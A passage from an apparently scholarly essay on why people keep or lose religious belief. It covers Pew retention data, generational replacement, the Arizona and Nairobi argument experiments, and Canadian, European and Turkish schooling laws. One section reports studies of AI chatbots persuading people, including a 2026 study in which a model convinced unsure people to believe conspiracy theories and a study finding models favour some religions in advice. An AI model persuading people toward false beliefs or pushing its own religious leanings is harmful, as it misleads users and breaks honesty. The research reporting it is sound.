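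Strictness doesn't guarantee that people stay. The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in the 1990s that heavy demands strengthen a church by driving off half-hearted members, so that those who remain are surrounded by committed people. But in Pew's data, only 54% of Americans raised in the demanding Latter-day Saint church still belong to it, compared with 57% for Catholics and 70% for Protestants. The Protestant figure is higher partly because Pew doesn't count moves between Protestant denominations as leaving. Hindus (82%), Muslims (77%) and Jews (76%) have the highest retention rates, perhaps because these religions are often tied to a family's ethnic background in the United States.

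The penalties for leaving a religion also complicate Henrich's theory. Regular worship is a credible sign of belief only if unbelievers wouldn't attend, but people who would lose their families by leaving have a strong reason to keep attending after they stop believing. A Jehovah's Witness who has privately stopped believing may keep attending, and his daughter will take his attendance as evidence that he believes.

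### Politics

Pew found that among Americans raised in a religion, 73% of those who are Republican or lean Republican still identify with it, compared with 56% of those who are Democrats or lean Democratic. Cranney and colleagues conclude from earlier research that Democrats and independents account for most of the American move away from religion. The difference between the parties could arise because churchgoers pick up conservative politics from their friends at church, or because liberals who dislike their church's politics leave it.

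The best-known argument that politics drives people out of religion came from the sociologists Michael Hout and Claude Fischer in 2002. The share of Americans who claimed no religion had risen from 7% to 14% during the 1990s. Hout and Fischer noticed that it had risen among liberals and moderates but hardly at all among conservatives, and that most people who claimed no religion still held fairly conventional religious beliefs. They concluded that many people with a weak tie to a church had stopped claiming a religion because they had come to associate religion with the political right.

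By this account, disaffiliation rose in the 1990s more than deconversion did. The people who left had learned about those they would be associated with, perhaps without learning anything about God. Pew's figures on people who took up a religion also offer the theory some support. Among people raised without a religion, Republicans are more likely than Democrats to have since adopted one. This would be expected if people adjust their religion to suit their politics, although joining a church may also have made some of them Republicans.

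Dropping a religious label can have larger effects later. A couple who stopped calling themselves Methodists in 1995 to protest television preachers may have gone on believing in God, but they probably stopped going to church, and their children grew up without seeing displays of religious commitment.

### Generational replacement

Whether Americans keep their childhood religion varies about as much by age as by party. Among those who grew up in a religion, 74% of people aged 65 and over still have it, compared with 55% of those under 30. As younger generations replace older ones, a difference like this can make a country much less religious even if no adult's religion changes.

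Suppose a country has five generations of equal size, and the share who are religious is 80%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 40%, from oldest to youngest. The average is 60%. If the oldest generation dies and a new one reaches adulthood in which 30% are religious, the average falls to 50%, although no adult has changed their mind. The last column of the table shows the result if every surviving generation also becomes three percentage points more religious as it ages.

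| Generation | Religious at the start (%) | After replacement (%) | After replacement, with ageing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | none left | none left |
| Second | 70 | 70 | 73 |
| Third | 60 | 60 | 63 |
| Fourth | 50 | 50 | 53 |
| Fifth | 40 | 40 | 43 |
| Sixth | not yet adult | 30 | 30 |
| Average | 60 | 50 | 52.4 |

In the last column, every adult generation has moved toward religion, yet the country is less religious than before. A falling national average is therefore not evidence that people who thought about religion for longer moved away from it.

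David Voas and Mark Chaves argued in 2016 that the United States was no longer the great exception to secularization. Sociologists had treated it as one because it was both modern and devout. But American religiosity had been declining for decades, they wrote, because each generation was less religious than the one before, as elsewhere in the West. Cranney and colleagues find the same pattern in a large yearly survey. Among Americans born in 1950, the percentage with no religion rose only from the low twenties to the mid-twenties between 2007 and 2022. Most of the national increase came from younger people who were already less religious when they entered the survey.

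Many people do leave religion. According to Pew, about seven in ten Americans who now have no religion grew up with one. Most of them left young, before surveys of adults could record the change, so generational replacement is partly the result of early deconversion. One study cited by Cranney and colleagues followed teenagers into early adulthood and found that the share with no religion rose from 16% at ages 13 to 17 to 27% at ages 18 to 23.

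### Three stages of decline

*The three stages of religious decline around the world* (Stolz, de Graaf and colleagues, 2025) proposes that religion declines across generations in a set order. Attendance at public worship falls first, then the importance people give to religion, and finally their willingness to say they belong to one. Attendance falls first because weekly worship takes time and effort, and affiliation lasts longest because calling oneself a Lutheran takes neither. Drawing on Henrich's theory, Stolz and colleagues argue that as medicine and welfare states take over some of what religion used to provide, parents keep teaching their children religion but stop backing it up with action, so the children take it less seriously.

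One study compared adults under 40 with older adults in Pew surveys from 111 countries. In Senegal, which is very religious, young people attend services less than their elders but are just as likely to call religion important and to identify with a religion. In Denmark, where few people of any age attend services, young people differ from their elders mainly in being less likely to identify with a religion. In countries between these two, younger and older adults tend to differ on all three measures.

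To test the order, Stolz and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each measure. Leaving out their adjustments, the share of people who are religious on that measure is 1 / (1 + e^(a(s − b))), where *s* is how secular the country is overall, *a* is how steeply the curve falls, and *b* is the value of *s* at which the share is one half. As they had predicted, *b* was lowest for attendance, somewhat higher for importance and much higher for belonging. A second set of surveys, from 58 countries, showed the same order.

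Some countries are exceptions to this pattern. In Russia, Georgia and other eastern post-communist countries, the generations differ little in how religious they are, and in some the young are more religious. Stolz and colleagues attribute this to communist repression followed by a nationalist revival. In Israel, Hackett (2025) explains, many older people are secular migrants from the former Soviet Union, while a large share of the young were born to Orthodox and ultra-Orthodox parents, so generational replacement is sustaining religion there. The same could happen worldwide for a time, because the most religious countries have the highest birth rates. Whether a population becomes more or less devout can therefore depend on birth rates, which are not evidence of what its members would think on reflection.

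The evidence that all countries are on the same path is much weaker than the evidence for differences between young and old. Stolz and colleagues estimate that the whole process takes about 250 years, but they have at most forty years of data for any country and must assume that every country moves at the same speed. Of the 17 countries they could follow over time, South Africa became more religious on every measure. Muslim countries have so far shown only the first two stages.

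If the order is right, attendance at worship declines across generations before the importance people give their religion. Someone whom an argument had persuaded that there is no God would lose the belief first and the habit of worship afterwards. The comparison is not exact, because the surveys did not track belief in God itself. But a decline that begins with the most burdensome part of religion looks more like people saving effort than discovering an error.

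Stolz and colleagues also expect people to justify each step away from religion after taking it. People who stop attending services would say that religion still matters to them, and people who stop belonging to a religion would say that they still have good values. This fits Pew's finding that Americans without a religion most often explain having none by saying that they can be moral without one.

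### Ageing and historical change in the Netherlands

A survey that follows the same people for years can begin to separate the effects of growing older from those of living through a secular period. *Secularization Trends Obscure Developmental Changes in Religiosity* (Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues, 2022) used eleven yearly survey waves from 14,348 Dutch people aged 16 to 101. It modelled each person's belief in God, prayer and attendance as a starting level plus one effect for each year of age and another for each survey wave.

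In the Netherlands, religiosity rose with age but fell over time. On a scale of belief in God from 0 to 5, each year of age added about 0.013 points and each new survey wave subtracted about 0.060. Over ten years, ageing would add 0.13 points and the passage of time would subtract 0.60, so the average person would become less sure of God. Young adults showed no decline due to age itself, so on this analysis, Dutch students who drift away from church are part of a nationwide decline.

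The effect of age may be smaller than it looks. A person's birth year is the survey year minus their age, so no statistical model can fully separate the effects of age, period and generation without further assumptions. Bleidorn and colleagues included age and survey year but left out generation. A woman of 75 may believe more than a woman of 30 because people turn to God as they get older, or because she went to school in the 1940s, and the estimated effect of age can include some of the effect of that schooling.

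The effect of time is harder to dismiss, and it qualifies the argument of Voas and Chaves. Dutch people of all ages became less religious between 2008 and 2019, so in the Netherlands, at least, generational replacement does not fully explain the decline. Many adults also changed during the same years. It seems more likely that they gradually prayed and went to church less as fewer of their neighbours did so than that they all learned something new about religion.

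### Whether these influences have anything to do with truth

Whether a person is religious seems to depend mostly on accidents of birth and upbringing. Hannah, the Adventist, might well not be one if her parents hadn't kept the Sabbath, or if she had been born in Denmark in 1990. These circumstances have no bearing on whether Adventist teaching is true. An atheist from a secular Danish family is in the same position. Philosophers have built arguments on irrelevant influences of this kind, and if the influences are as strong as they seem, independence fails for a great many believers and nonbelievers.

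Learning from trustworthy people is reasonable, and for a child it is often the only option. It is more reasonable when the learner can see whether people act on their professed beliefs, because this helps to weed out those who don't mean what they say. A boy whose parents profess a faith but never act on it has a real clue about what they think. Hypocrisy among the clergy can also be some evidence, since a parishioner may fairly wonder what men who have studied God for decades believe if they act as though God isn't watching.

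A display shows that someone is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. The man with solar panels has seen his electricity bills, so his satisfaction is some evidence that the panels work. Believers and unbelievers disagree about whether a mother who fasts has seen anything comparable. Believers may say that she has felt God's presence and is reporting what she knows. If she hasn't, or if the feeling has some other source, her fasting shows only how firmly she believes.

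Another problem is that devout people everywhere make sacrifices. Muslims fast for a month, Hindus walk for days to a shrine, and Hannah gives away a tenth of her income. A child who has seen only one of these has some reason to favour that religion, but she has much less once she grows up and learns about the others, because the sacrifices support claims that can't all be true. They might still count in favour of something the religions share. So a belief that was reasonable for Hannah at seven might need other support at forty, and a theory that asks what she would want if fully informed has to assume she knows about the sacrifices people make for other religions.

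She could also ask how her parents came to believe. If they kept the Sabbath because they had watched their own parents keep it, even many years of their observance add little to her grandparents' example.

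## Experiments that expose people to arguments about religion

Upbringing may predict religion so well partly because few people encounter a good argument against the beliefs they grew up with. Experiments can show how such an argument affects believers in general, including those it doesn't persuade, but only a handful of researchers have run such experiments on religion.

### A lecture by Richard Dawkins

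*The Devil's Advocate* (Shariff, Cohen and Norenzayan, 2008) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, conducted with 106 undergraduates at Arizona State University. Most had grown up as Christians, and 17 had grown up with no religion. The researchers randomly assigned 45 students to read part of a lecture by Richard Dawkins, the biologist and critic of religion, and write briefly about how they felt about his position. The other 61 wrote about their favourite foods.

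In the lecture, Dawkins attacks the argument from design, which infers a designer from the complexity of living things. He argues that evolution can build complexity from small changes and selection, so life doesn't need a designer. He says a designer would make the problem worse, because a being able to design the universe would also have to be very complex, and its complexity would be unexplained.

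All the students then rated six statements, such as "I consider myself a religious person", from 1 to 5. Those who had read Dawkins scored 0.70 standard deviations lower than the others on the six statements combined. On "I believe in God" alone, they scored 1.01 standard deviations lower, a gap of more than one point.

Having just read an attack on religion in a university study, some of the students may have played down their faith in their answers to please a scientist, and others may have felt free to admit how little faith they had. So Shariff and colleagues also used a reaction-time test, which is harder to fake. The students sorted words as fast as they could, as in the Irish experiment on priests. Someone who associates religion with truth should be faster when words such as "god" and "soul" are paired with words meaning true than when they are paired with words meaning false. This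 association was 0.40 standard deviations weaker in the Dawkins readers than in the others.

The reaction-time result makes it unlikely that the students were only pretending, but the experiment has other weaknesses. Shariff and colleagues measured belief only once, after the reading, so when they write that belief in God "dropped", they are describing a difference between two groups. Groups this small can differ by chance even with random assignment. By a rough calculation, the true effect on religiosity could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.1 standard deviations.

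The experiment also had no follow-up. Shariff and colleagues say they don't know how long the effect lasts, and suggest that a religious community might soon overwhelm a brief encounter with a secular argument. The control group wrote about food, so the experiment can't separate the effect of Dawkins's reasoning from the effect of hearing a confident scientist dismiss religion. A third group that read an equally confident dismissal with no argument could have helped separate the two.

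### The argument from evil in Nairobi

A larger experiment, with an analysis plan registered in advance, compared two kinds of argument. For *Atheist primes reduce religiosity and subjective wellbeing*, Haushofer and Reisinger (2018) recruited 318 university students in Nairobi, 84% of whom called themselves Christian. Each student watched one of three four-minute videos with the same Kenyan narrator. The "scientific" video gave much the same argument as Dawkins's lecture, the "emotional" one was about suffering, and the control video recommended eating vegetables.

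Students who saw the video about suffering reported being 0.40 standard deviations less religious than those who saw the one about vegetables. After a correction for testing several outcomes, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff. Students who saw the scientific video reported being 0.26 standard deviations less religious, but this difference was not statistically significant. Neither video significantly affected results on a reaction-time test in the full sample, although the one about suffering seemed to affect men's results.

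One or both arguments probably made these students somewhat less religious for the moment. Haushofer and Reisinger conclude that emotional arguments reduce religiosity and scientific ones do not, but their data don't support that contrast. The two effects differ by 0.14, with a standard error (a measure of how much an estimate varies by chance) of 0.19, so the scientific argument could easily be as powerful as the emotional one. The scientific estimate is also in the same direction as the Arizona result.

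The label "emotional" is also misleading. The narrator tells the students that nine million children die each year before the age of five, and that a God who allows this is "either powerless or evil". This is a version of the argument from evil, one of the oldest in the philosophy of religion, which holds that if God were able and willing to prevent such suffering, it would not happen, so there is no such God. Its subject upsets people, but it still has premises and a conclusion. Believers have several replies, for instance that God has reasons people can't understand. A student who becomes less sure of God after hearing the argument may be reasoning as well as one who is moved by a point about natural selection.

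Much of the rest of the video is moral criticism. The narrator says that the Bible defends slavery and that God sends people to hell for being born into the wrong religion, an injustice that also troubled many of the former Christians in Wright and colleagues' study. He calls belief in God "morally reprehensible" and ends by saying that God either does not exist or is evil. A student could accept all this and still think that God exists, but care much less about religion. The questionnaire combined belief in God with how important religion is to the person, so an overall score can't show which changed.

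Brandt would have allowed only part of the video in his test of desires. The number of children who die is public evidence, and picturing those deaths is close to what he intended, but he banned evaluative language, which would rule out the word "reprehensible". Most of the students probably already knew that many children die young. If the video changed their minds, it may have done so by making them think about a familiar fact and connect it with their belief in God, which is the same effect that Brandt's procedure relies on.

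Arguments can also work in the other direction. Haushofer and Reisinger cite experiments by Preston and Epley in which arguments for science as the ultimate explanation of the universe made people evaluate God more negatively, and arguments for God as the ultimate explanation had the opposite effect. Even a prompt to reflect, without any argument, may affect belief. In *Reflection increases belief in God through self-questioning among non-believers*, such a prompt raised non-believers' belief in God.

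### Whether belief hardens when challenged

Arguments against religion did not make people more religious on average in either Arizona or Nairobi. Some psychologists have long expected contrary evidence to strengthen a committed person's belief, an outcome now called a backfire effect.

In the classic experiment on religion, published in 1975, the psychologist C. Daniel Batson asked high-school girls to state publicly whether they believed that Jesus was the Son of God. They then read an invented article claiming that newly discovered documents showed the first Christians had made up the resurrection. Believers who accepted the article as genuine expressed stronger belief afterwards than before, while those who rejected it did not.

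This result is striking because belief grew stronger in the girls who thought the evidence against it was good. But Batson could not randomly assign girls to accept or reject the article, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Only a minority of the believers accepted it, and all the believers had just declared their faith in front of others. Having done so, a girl may insist on her faith more strongly a few minutes later without being any surer in private.

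Batson was testing a theory that the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter made famous in their 1956 book *When Prophecy Fails*. They and their paid observers had secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed she received messages from extraterrestrials. Martin predicted that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. When neither came, according to the book, the committed members kept their faith and began eagerly seeking converts, although they had avoided publicity before. Festinger explained this as an attempt to reduce "cognitive dissonance", the discomfort of holding conflicting ideas.

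The story has not held up well. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) compared the book with the researchers' notes, which had been sealed in an archive. He found that the group had been recruiting for months. Martin said the aliens had told her to spread the news, and one of her followers had already published her prediction in a magazine. Soon after the flood failed to arrive, she told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up. The group broke up, and the 24 volumes of teachings that her later followers compiled contain no defense or description of the prediction.

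The observers also interfered with the group they were studying. Its members revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night of the failure, he criticized Martin's first attempt to explain it, left the house, and asked her follower Charles Laughead for help with his doubts. Laughead, who had lost his job over the prophecy, answered with a speech that became important evidence for the theory. "I've given up just about everything. I've cut every bridge," he said, adding that he could not let himself doubt. Riecken went back in and announced that his own doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote a new message, according to which God had called off the flood because of the group's goodness.

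Kelly sometimes infers loss of belief from silence. He found no record of Laughead or his wife recanting, only that they stopped promoting the prophecy. They and Martin also kept believing in messages from space, but this isn't the hardening that Festinger described. The flood's failure to come was strong evidence against the prediction but much weaker evidence against the existence of aliens, so it would make sense to give up the first belief more readily. Gudrun and Werner similarly remained Christians when they left the Jehovah's Witnesses after 1975.

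Kelly lists several later studies, including two about the Jehovah's Witnesses, that found less recruiting or weaker conviction after a prediction failed. He also argues that scholars have overestimated how often groups survive failed predictions, because groups that still exist are easier to study.

### Van Leeuwen and Levy

The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen thinks psychologists should not expect religious belief to follow evidence. In "Religious credence is not factual belief" (2014), he distinguishes two attitudes that people both call belief. A factual belief, such as that the shop closes at five, guides what a person does in every setting, and strong contrary evidence removes it even if the person wants to keep it. If Hannah sees the shop open at six, she can't go on believing that it closed at five.

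According to Van Leeuwen, a religious credence is more like a committed form of imagining than a factual belief. It guides people mainly in certain settings, such as worship, and depends more on the authority of a prophet or priest than on evidence. He cites, for example, research in Madagascar, where people were more likely to say that a dead man's mind still worked after hearing a story about his tomb than after hearing one about his corpse. A factual belief should not depend on the setting in this way.

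Neil Levy replied in 2017 that religious beliefs are factual beliefs, and that other factual beliefs are also sensitive to context. For example, a student may give the right answer about falling objects in a physics exam but rely on a mistaken intuition when she throws a ball, and we don't conclude from this that she only imagines the laws of physics. Some ideas are harder to keep in mind than others, and a strange or abstract one may guide people only when something reminds them of it.

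Van Leeuwen also says that believers who appear to follow the evidence are playing "the Evidence Game", in which they act as if their credence rested on evidence, though it would survive without any. This makes his view hard to test, because he can interpret a believer who cites archaeology as playing the game. But he does predict that the credence will usually survive strong contrary evidence.

Haushofer and Reisinger reasonably take their results as a sign that religious beliefs sometimes respond to evidence, but the fall was small enough to be compatible with both Van Leeuwen's view and Levy's. Van Leeuwen can point out that the students still averaged 24 out of 30 on the religiosity questions, and argue that a factual belief would have disappeared. Levy can answer that factual beliefs seldom disappear after four minutes of argument either. A biologist who watched a clever video against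 evolution might feel a little less sure of evolution but still believe in it, because she has many other reasons to.

Van Leeuwen's account has trouble with people who leave a religion over its claims, if he means it to cover every believer. Werner, who compared the Bible with Assyrian and Egyptian writings and changed his idea of God, seems to have treated his faith as a set of claims that could be wrong. Perhaps some believers treat their religion this way and others have the attitude Van Leeuwen describes. If so, someone who never expected evidence for her religion would be largely unaffected by evidence against it. In principle she could know that there is no God and keep her religious credence, so giving her all the facts might change what she wants much less than theories of informed desire suggest.

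### Conversations with AI about conspiracy theories

Before 2024, many psychologists thought of conspiracy theories much as Van Leeuwen thinks of religion. They thought people believed the theories because doing so gave them certainty or made them feel special, so facts would not change their minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that the facts presented to believers had been too general. Believers often know a great deal about their theory, and two people may believe the same theory for different reasons.

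In a set of studies, 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo then replied to each person's own reasons over three rounds, which took about eight minutes. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with the model, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Everyone rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. In the first of two main studies, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group, and 27% of the people who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the controls. The effect had not faded two months later.

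Other teams have since varied the design. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, studied 1,224 Americans who believed antisemitic conspiracy theories, which are often tied to religious or ethnic identity. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, recruited 955 people, including some who believed no conspiracy theory but held another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. The table shows the immediate fall in belief in each study.

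| Study | Belief under discussion | Fall (points out of 100) | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, first study | Conspiracy theory | 16.8 | Unrelated conversation |
| Costello and colleagues, second study | Conspiracy theory | 12.3 | Unrelated conversation |
| Rabb and colleagues | Antisemitic conspiracy theory | 13.1 | Unrelated conversation |
| Boissin and colleagues | Conspiracy theory | 10 | Person's earlier rating |
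| Boissin and colleagues | Other belief that experts reject | 5 | Person's earlier rating |

In Boissin and colleagues' study, belief fell by about 12% of its starting level for conspiracy theories and 6% for the other beliefs. Telling participants that they were talking to an expert rather than an AI made no detectable difference. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots persuade people even though people recognize them as AI.

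Rabb and colleagues included the comparison missing from the Arizona and Nairobi experiments. They told a third group that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory but gave no counter-arguments. The conversation lowered belief by 9.3 points more than this statement did, so most of its effect came from something other than learning that the researchers disapproved. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people and found that the effect persisted in most of them. Rabb and colleagues cite that work as evidence that the factual content accounts for most of the persuasion.

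Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, are less sure. They read the published conversations from the original study and found that the model often asked open questions and affirmed what people said, as a counsellor might. But resistance was central among the people most invested in their theory, one of whom told the model it was "a pile of wires and electrical impulses". They worry that such people may have left with their beliefs reinforced. This could have happened to individuals, but Costello and colleagues estimated the effect for many kinds of participant and found that belief fell in every subgroup, so it can't have been common.

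These studies support responsiveness more strongly than anything else in this section. Participants encountered relevant facts, and many changed their minds. But people can respond to arguments without getting closer to the truth. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model argued for or against a conspiracy theory with people who were unsure about it. As the title indicates, the model could also persuade people to believe the theory. A theory of informed desire therefore can't rely on exposure to arguments alone, because someone also has to make sure that the arguments are good.

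How long the changes last is less clear than the first study suggests. Rabb and colleagues estimate that about half of their effect remained after a month. Average belief among people who had discussed their theory fell from 82 to 67, then rose only to 70, but by then belief had also fallen in the control group. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), a conversation with a chatbot changed attitudes to immigration by 0.36 scale points immediately afterward and 0.21 after five weeks, and a video of a human advocate had about the same effect.

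Rabb and colleagues also asked how favourably people viewed Jews, which bears on whether correcting a belief changes related attitudes. On average, the correction made no difference. Among the 266 people who started with an unfavourable view, favourability rose about 7 points more than in the control group, on a 100-point scale. A direct comparison a month later found no significant difference, though the group was small. Correcting the belief seems to have softened hostile attitudes somewhat, at least for a while, without removing them.

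### Why religion may be harder to change

No one seems to have published a trial of this kind on religious belief, and there are several reasons to doubt that one would produce falls as large.

Most conspiracy theories make checkable claims, for example about how a building collapsed. A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 of the model's statements for Costello and colleagues and found that 127 were true. A fact-checker could also check claims about when the Gospels were written, but not the claim that God exists. A model could still present the argument from evil accurately and answer objections to it, but it couldn't tell a believer that the matter is settled.

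Religion also matters more to most believers than a conspiracy theory about the moon landings does to the people who hold it. Among participants who rated their conspiracy theory as extremely important to their view of the world, belief fell by only about 6 points, and the true figure could be close to zero. Even these people could usually change their minds without losing a marriage or a job. Costello and colleagues say they don't know whether their method would work on people active in conspiracy groups, who are probably the closest parallel to regular churchgoers.

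Churchgoers who begin to doubt will be among believers again within a week, whereas the participants in the conspiracy studies may have kept their new opinions for two months partly because nobody around them argued back. Many believers have also already heard the main objections, along with a reply to each from someone they trust. A chatbot that repeats those objections adds little, though one that answers their particular replies might do better.

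But similar predictions about conspiracy theories were wrong. Rabb and colleagues chose theories with centuries of prejudice behind them, expecting a harder test, and found that belief fell about as much as before. Religious participants in Costello and colleagues' research were not consistently harder to persuade, so believers are not generally closed to evidence. They may not object to hearing it from an AI either. Zheng et al. (2026) surveyed 695 Americans for *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* and found that more religious respondents were more open to moral advice from AI.

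A trial would need a model that argues fairly for whichever side it represents. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models prompts in which a user belonged to one religion, felt drawn to another and asked for the model's thoughts. The models tended to encourage people to become Catholics, Bahá'ís or Sikhs and were less encouraging about becoming atheists, agnostics or Jehovah's Witnesses. The study did not measure whether such advice changes anyone's mind. But if an experimenter simply let believers discuss their faith with a chatbot, the results might reflect that chatbot's leanings.

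The trial would also be ethically difficult, which may be one reason nobody has run it. After a study of conspiracy theories, researchers can correct anything false that the model said, but they can't tell a former believer whether God exists. In Nairobi, men who watched the video about suffering rated their lives 0.38 standard deviations lower than men in the control group, although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Believers who lost their faith in an experiment might also lose friends, and a debriefing would not restore those friendships.

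### A lower score and a lost faith

A trial can lower average belief without producing a single deconversion. Suppose 100 believers each rate their certainty that God exists at 85 out of 100, and after a conversation the average is 72. Everyone may have dropped 13 points and still believe, or 16 people may have dropped to 4 while the others didn't change. Only in the second case has anyone lost their faith. This is why the share who ended below the midpoint in the conspiracy study (27%) is more informative than the average fall of 16.8 points. Neither experiment on religion reports a comparable figure.

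Someone who no longer believes in God has met one or perhaps two of Streib and Keller's five criteria for deconversion. The experiments in Arizona and Nairobi did not track whether participants stopped praying or left their church. The conspiracy studies went slightly further by asking people what they intended to do, though this is weaker evidence than their actual behavior. People who had discussed their theory became more willing to ignore or argue with others who believed it, but their intention to join protests supporting it, which was already low, did not fall significantly.

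A brief loss of confidence could also start a long decline like that of the Dutch leavers, or it could fade within days. To find out, researchers would have to measure belief before the conversation and again several years later, and record attendance, membership and values. They would also have to give some unbelievers the best arguments for God, since researchers testing responsiveness should not assume which way people ought to move.

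Even that design could miss an argument's delayed effect. If a psychologist had tested Daniel, the Baptist deacon, on the day he first read about the contradictions in the Gospels, his confidence might have dropped a few points. A year later it would have been back to normal, and the psychologist would have concluded that the argument had no lasting effect. But the contradictions may have helped to end his faith nineteen years later.

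## Schooling, reflective thinking and expertise

A twenty-minute experiment can show how one argument affects people, but not how years of learning do. Nobody is fully informed in Railton's or Smith's sense, but some people come closer than most, including those who stayed in school longer, those who habitually check their first impressions, and philosophers of religion. If better information or more reflection moves people toward or away from religion, these groups should differ from everyone else in how religious they are.

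People with more schooling, a more reflective thinking style or more expertise do differ from others in religious belief, though not all in the same direction. Selection makes these differences hard to interpret, because people who get more schooling, for example, often differed beforehand from people who get less. If most students in a philosophy of religion course enrolled because they were devout, a survey of the class would show who takes such courses, but very little about how the courses affect faith.

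### Education and religion in the United States

Pew Research Center (2017) reports that Americans with more education pray less, consider religion less important and are less likely to believe in God. But college graduates attend services as often as other Americans. Among Christians, who made up 71% of adults, the more educated are about as religious as the less educated. The overall gap must therefore come mainly from people who aren't Christians, perhaps because more graduates have no religion.

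According to an analysis in Religion Unplugged, an online magazine, more educated Americans attended religious services more often in every wave of the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey. In many years, people with a graduate degree were 50% more likely to attend weekly than people without a high school diploma.

None of this shows what education does to people. Teenagers who like joining groups and can sit through long talks may be more likely both to earn a degree and to attend church, even if neither affects the other. In *The Effect of Education on Religion*, the economist Daniel Hungerman (2013) describes two conflicting patterns in the General Social Survey. Americans with more schooling attend services more often than those with less, but over the decades the survey covers, schooling rose and attendance fell. One could use the same data to argue that education increases attendance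 or reduces it.

### How school-leaving laws separate cause from selection

Governments come close to running an experiment on schooling and religion whenever they raise the school-leaving age. In the ideal experiment, which no researcher can run, a researcher would make one of two similar groups of teenagers stay in school longer and ask both groups about religion thirty years later.

In 1961, Quebec raised the school-leaving age from 14 to 15. Children who turned 14 in 1960 could leave before they turned 15, but those who turned 14 in 1961 could not. Since children don't choose when they are born, the two age groups should be much alike except for the law. Hungerman compared such groups as adults, using later censuses. From the 1961 group onward, average schooling was a little over 0.2 years higher, and the share of people with no religion was about one percentage point higher. The increase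 in schooling was small because most children would have stayed anyway. If the law affected religion only by keeping children in school, a full year of schooling would raise the share with no religion by about five points (1 divided by 0.2).

Religion declined unusually fast in Quebec in the 1960s, so figures from one province might be misleading. Hungerman therefore studied changes to schooling laws in seven provinces between 1938 and 1969, using data on 755,386 people. He estimates that an extra year of school raises the share with no religion by between 4.4 and 5.7 percentage points, a large effect given that only 8.5% of the people in his data had no religion. Excluding Quebec barely changes the result. Neither schooling nor religious affiliation showed a steady trend in the years before a province changed its law, which makes it less likely that the laws merely coincided with a decline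 already under way.

When Hungerman compared the same Canadians without using the laws, the result reversed, and people with more schooling were *less* likely to have no religion. He suggests that a taste for civic life or abstract ideas leads some people to get more schooling and also to be more religious, which hides the effect of the schooling itself.

Hungerman's estimate applies only to teenagers whom the laws kept in school and who would otherwise have left at about 14 or 15. It can't show how university affects 20-year-olds, so it doesn't conflict with the American figures on graduates. It also concerns disaffiliation, because the census recorded people's religion but not their belief in God. Hungerman calculates that rising education could explain most of the growth in the number of Canadians without a religion between 1971 and 2001, but this holds only if an extra year of school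 affects everyone as it affected those teenagers.

### Europe and Turkey

Evidence from other countries covers more than affiliation. Mocan and Pogorelova (2017), in *Compulsory schooling laws and formation of beliefs*, used schooling reforms in 14 European countries, mostly from the 1960s and 1970s. They found that extra schooling made people describe themselves as less religious, attend services less and pray less. People can pray unseen, so the drop in prayer is harder to explain as a change in what neighbours expect.

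The same reforms also made people less superstitious. The Economist (2014), covering an earlier version of the work, reported that each extra year of school reduced superstitious practices by 11 percentage points. Two fifths of the people surveyed said they consulted horoscopes, and a quarter thought lucky charms could protect them. Schools seldom teach against lucky charms directly, so the pupils probably picked up something more general, such as a habit of asking how people know what they claim, or they may have learned which beliefs educated people laugh at.

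The largest estimates come from Turkey, where the government raised compulsory secular schooling from five years to eight in August 1997. Children who had finished fifth grade that spring could leave school, but those a grade behind had to stay through eighth. In *Does Secular Education Impact Religiosity, Electoral Participation and the Propensity to Vote*, Cesur and Mocan (2014) use a 2012 national survey of adults to estimate the effects on religiosity. They estimate that women who completed middle school because of the law were about 30 percentage points less likely to call themselves religious, and about 40 points less likely to cover their heads, than they would have been with only elementary school. They found no statistically significant effect on men's religiosity.

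Only the girls responded, which is odd if the pupils had learned something that cast doubt on Islam, since the boys presumably sat through the same lessons. This may be partly statistical, because the law raised girls' schooling more than boys', which makes an effect on women easier to detect. But three more years outside the home may also have given girls new friends and more say in how they dressed. Cesur and Mocan mention wider social networks and new experiences as possible causes. They found little sign that the effect came from moving to a city or taking a job.

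The government also intended the law to limit religious education, so the comparison may be partly between secular and religious teaching, not just between more and less schooling. An earlier study of the same reform by Selim Gulesci and Erik Meyersson found that married women studied the Qur'an less but found no significant change in whether they prayed five times a day or fasted during Ramadan. Cesur and Mocan criticize that study for its small sample and for using the wrong cut-off date, but they acknowledge that some of its estimates for prayer and fasting were very small as well as uncertain. Schooling may have changed how Turkish women dressed and described themselves more than how they worshipped.

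These reforms are the best evidence that something about education weakens religion, at least for some people. They are much less informative about whether facts and arguments are the cause. A 14-year-old who stays in school for another year learns more mathematics and history, but she is unlikely to study the case against God. In Quebec, religious studies was one of the subjects. She also meets more people from outside her family, and later she may earn more and marry someone different. Responsiveness requires the facts to make a difference, but a school-leaving law changes all these things at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the facts.

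Even the total effect of education may be modest compared with other influences. A University of Nebraska–Lincoln news article (2015) describes an international study in which people with university degrees participated relatively little in religion. In the article, the sociologist Philip Schwadel said that sex, marital status and age affect religiosity considerably more than higher education does.

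### Prompting people to think

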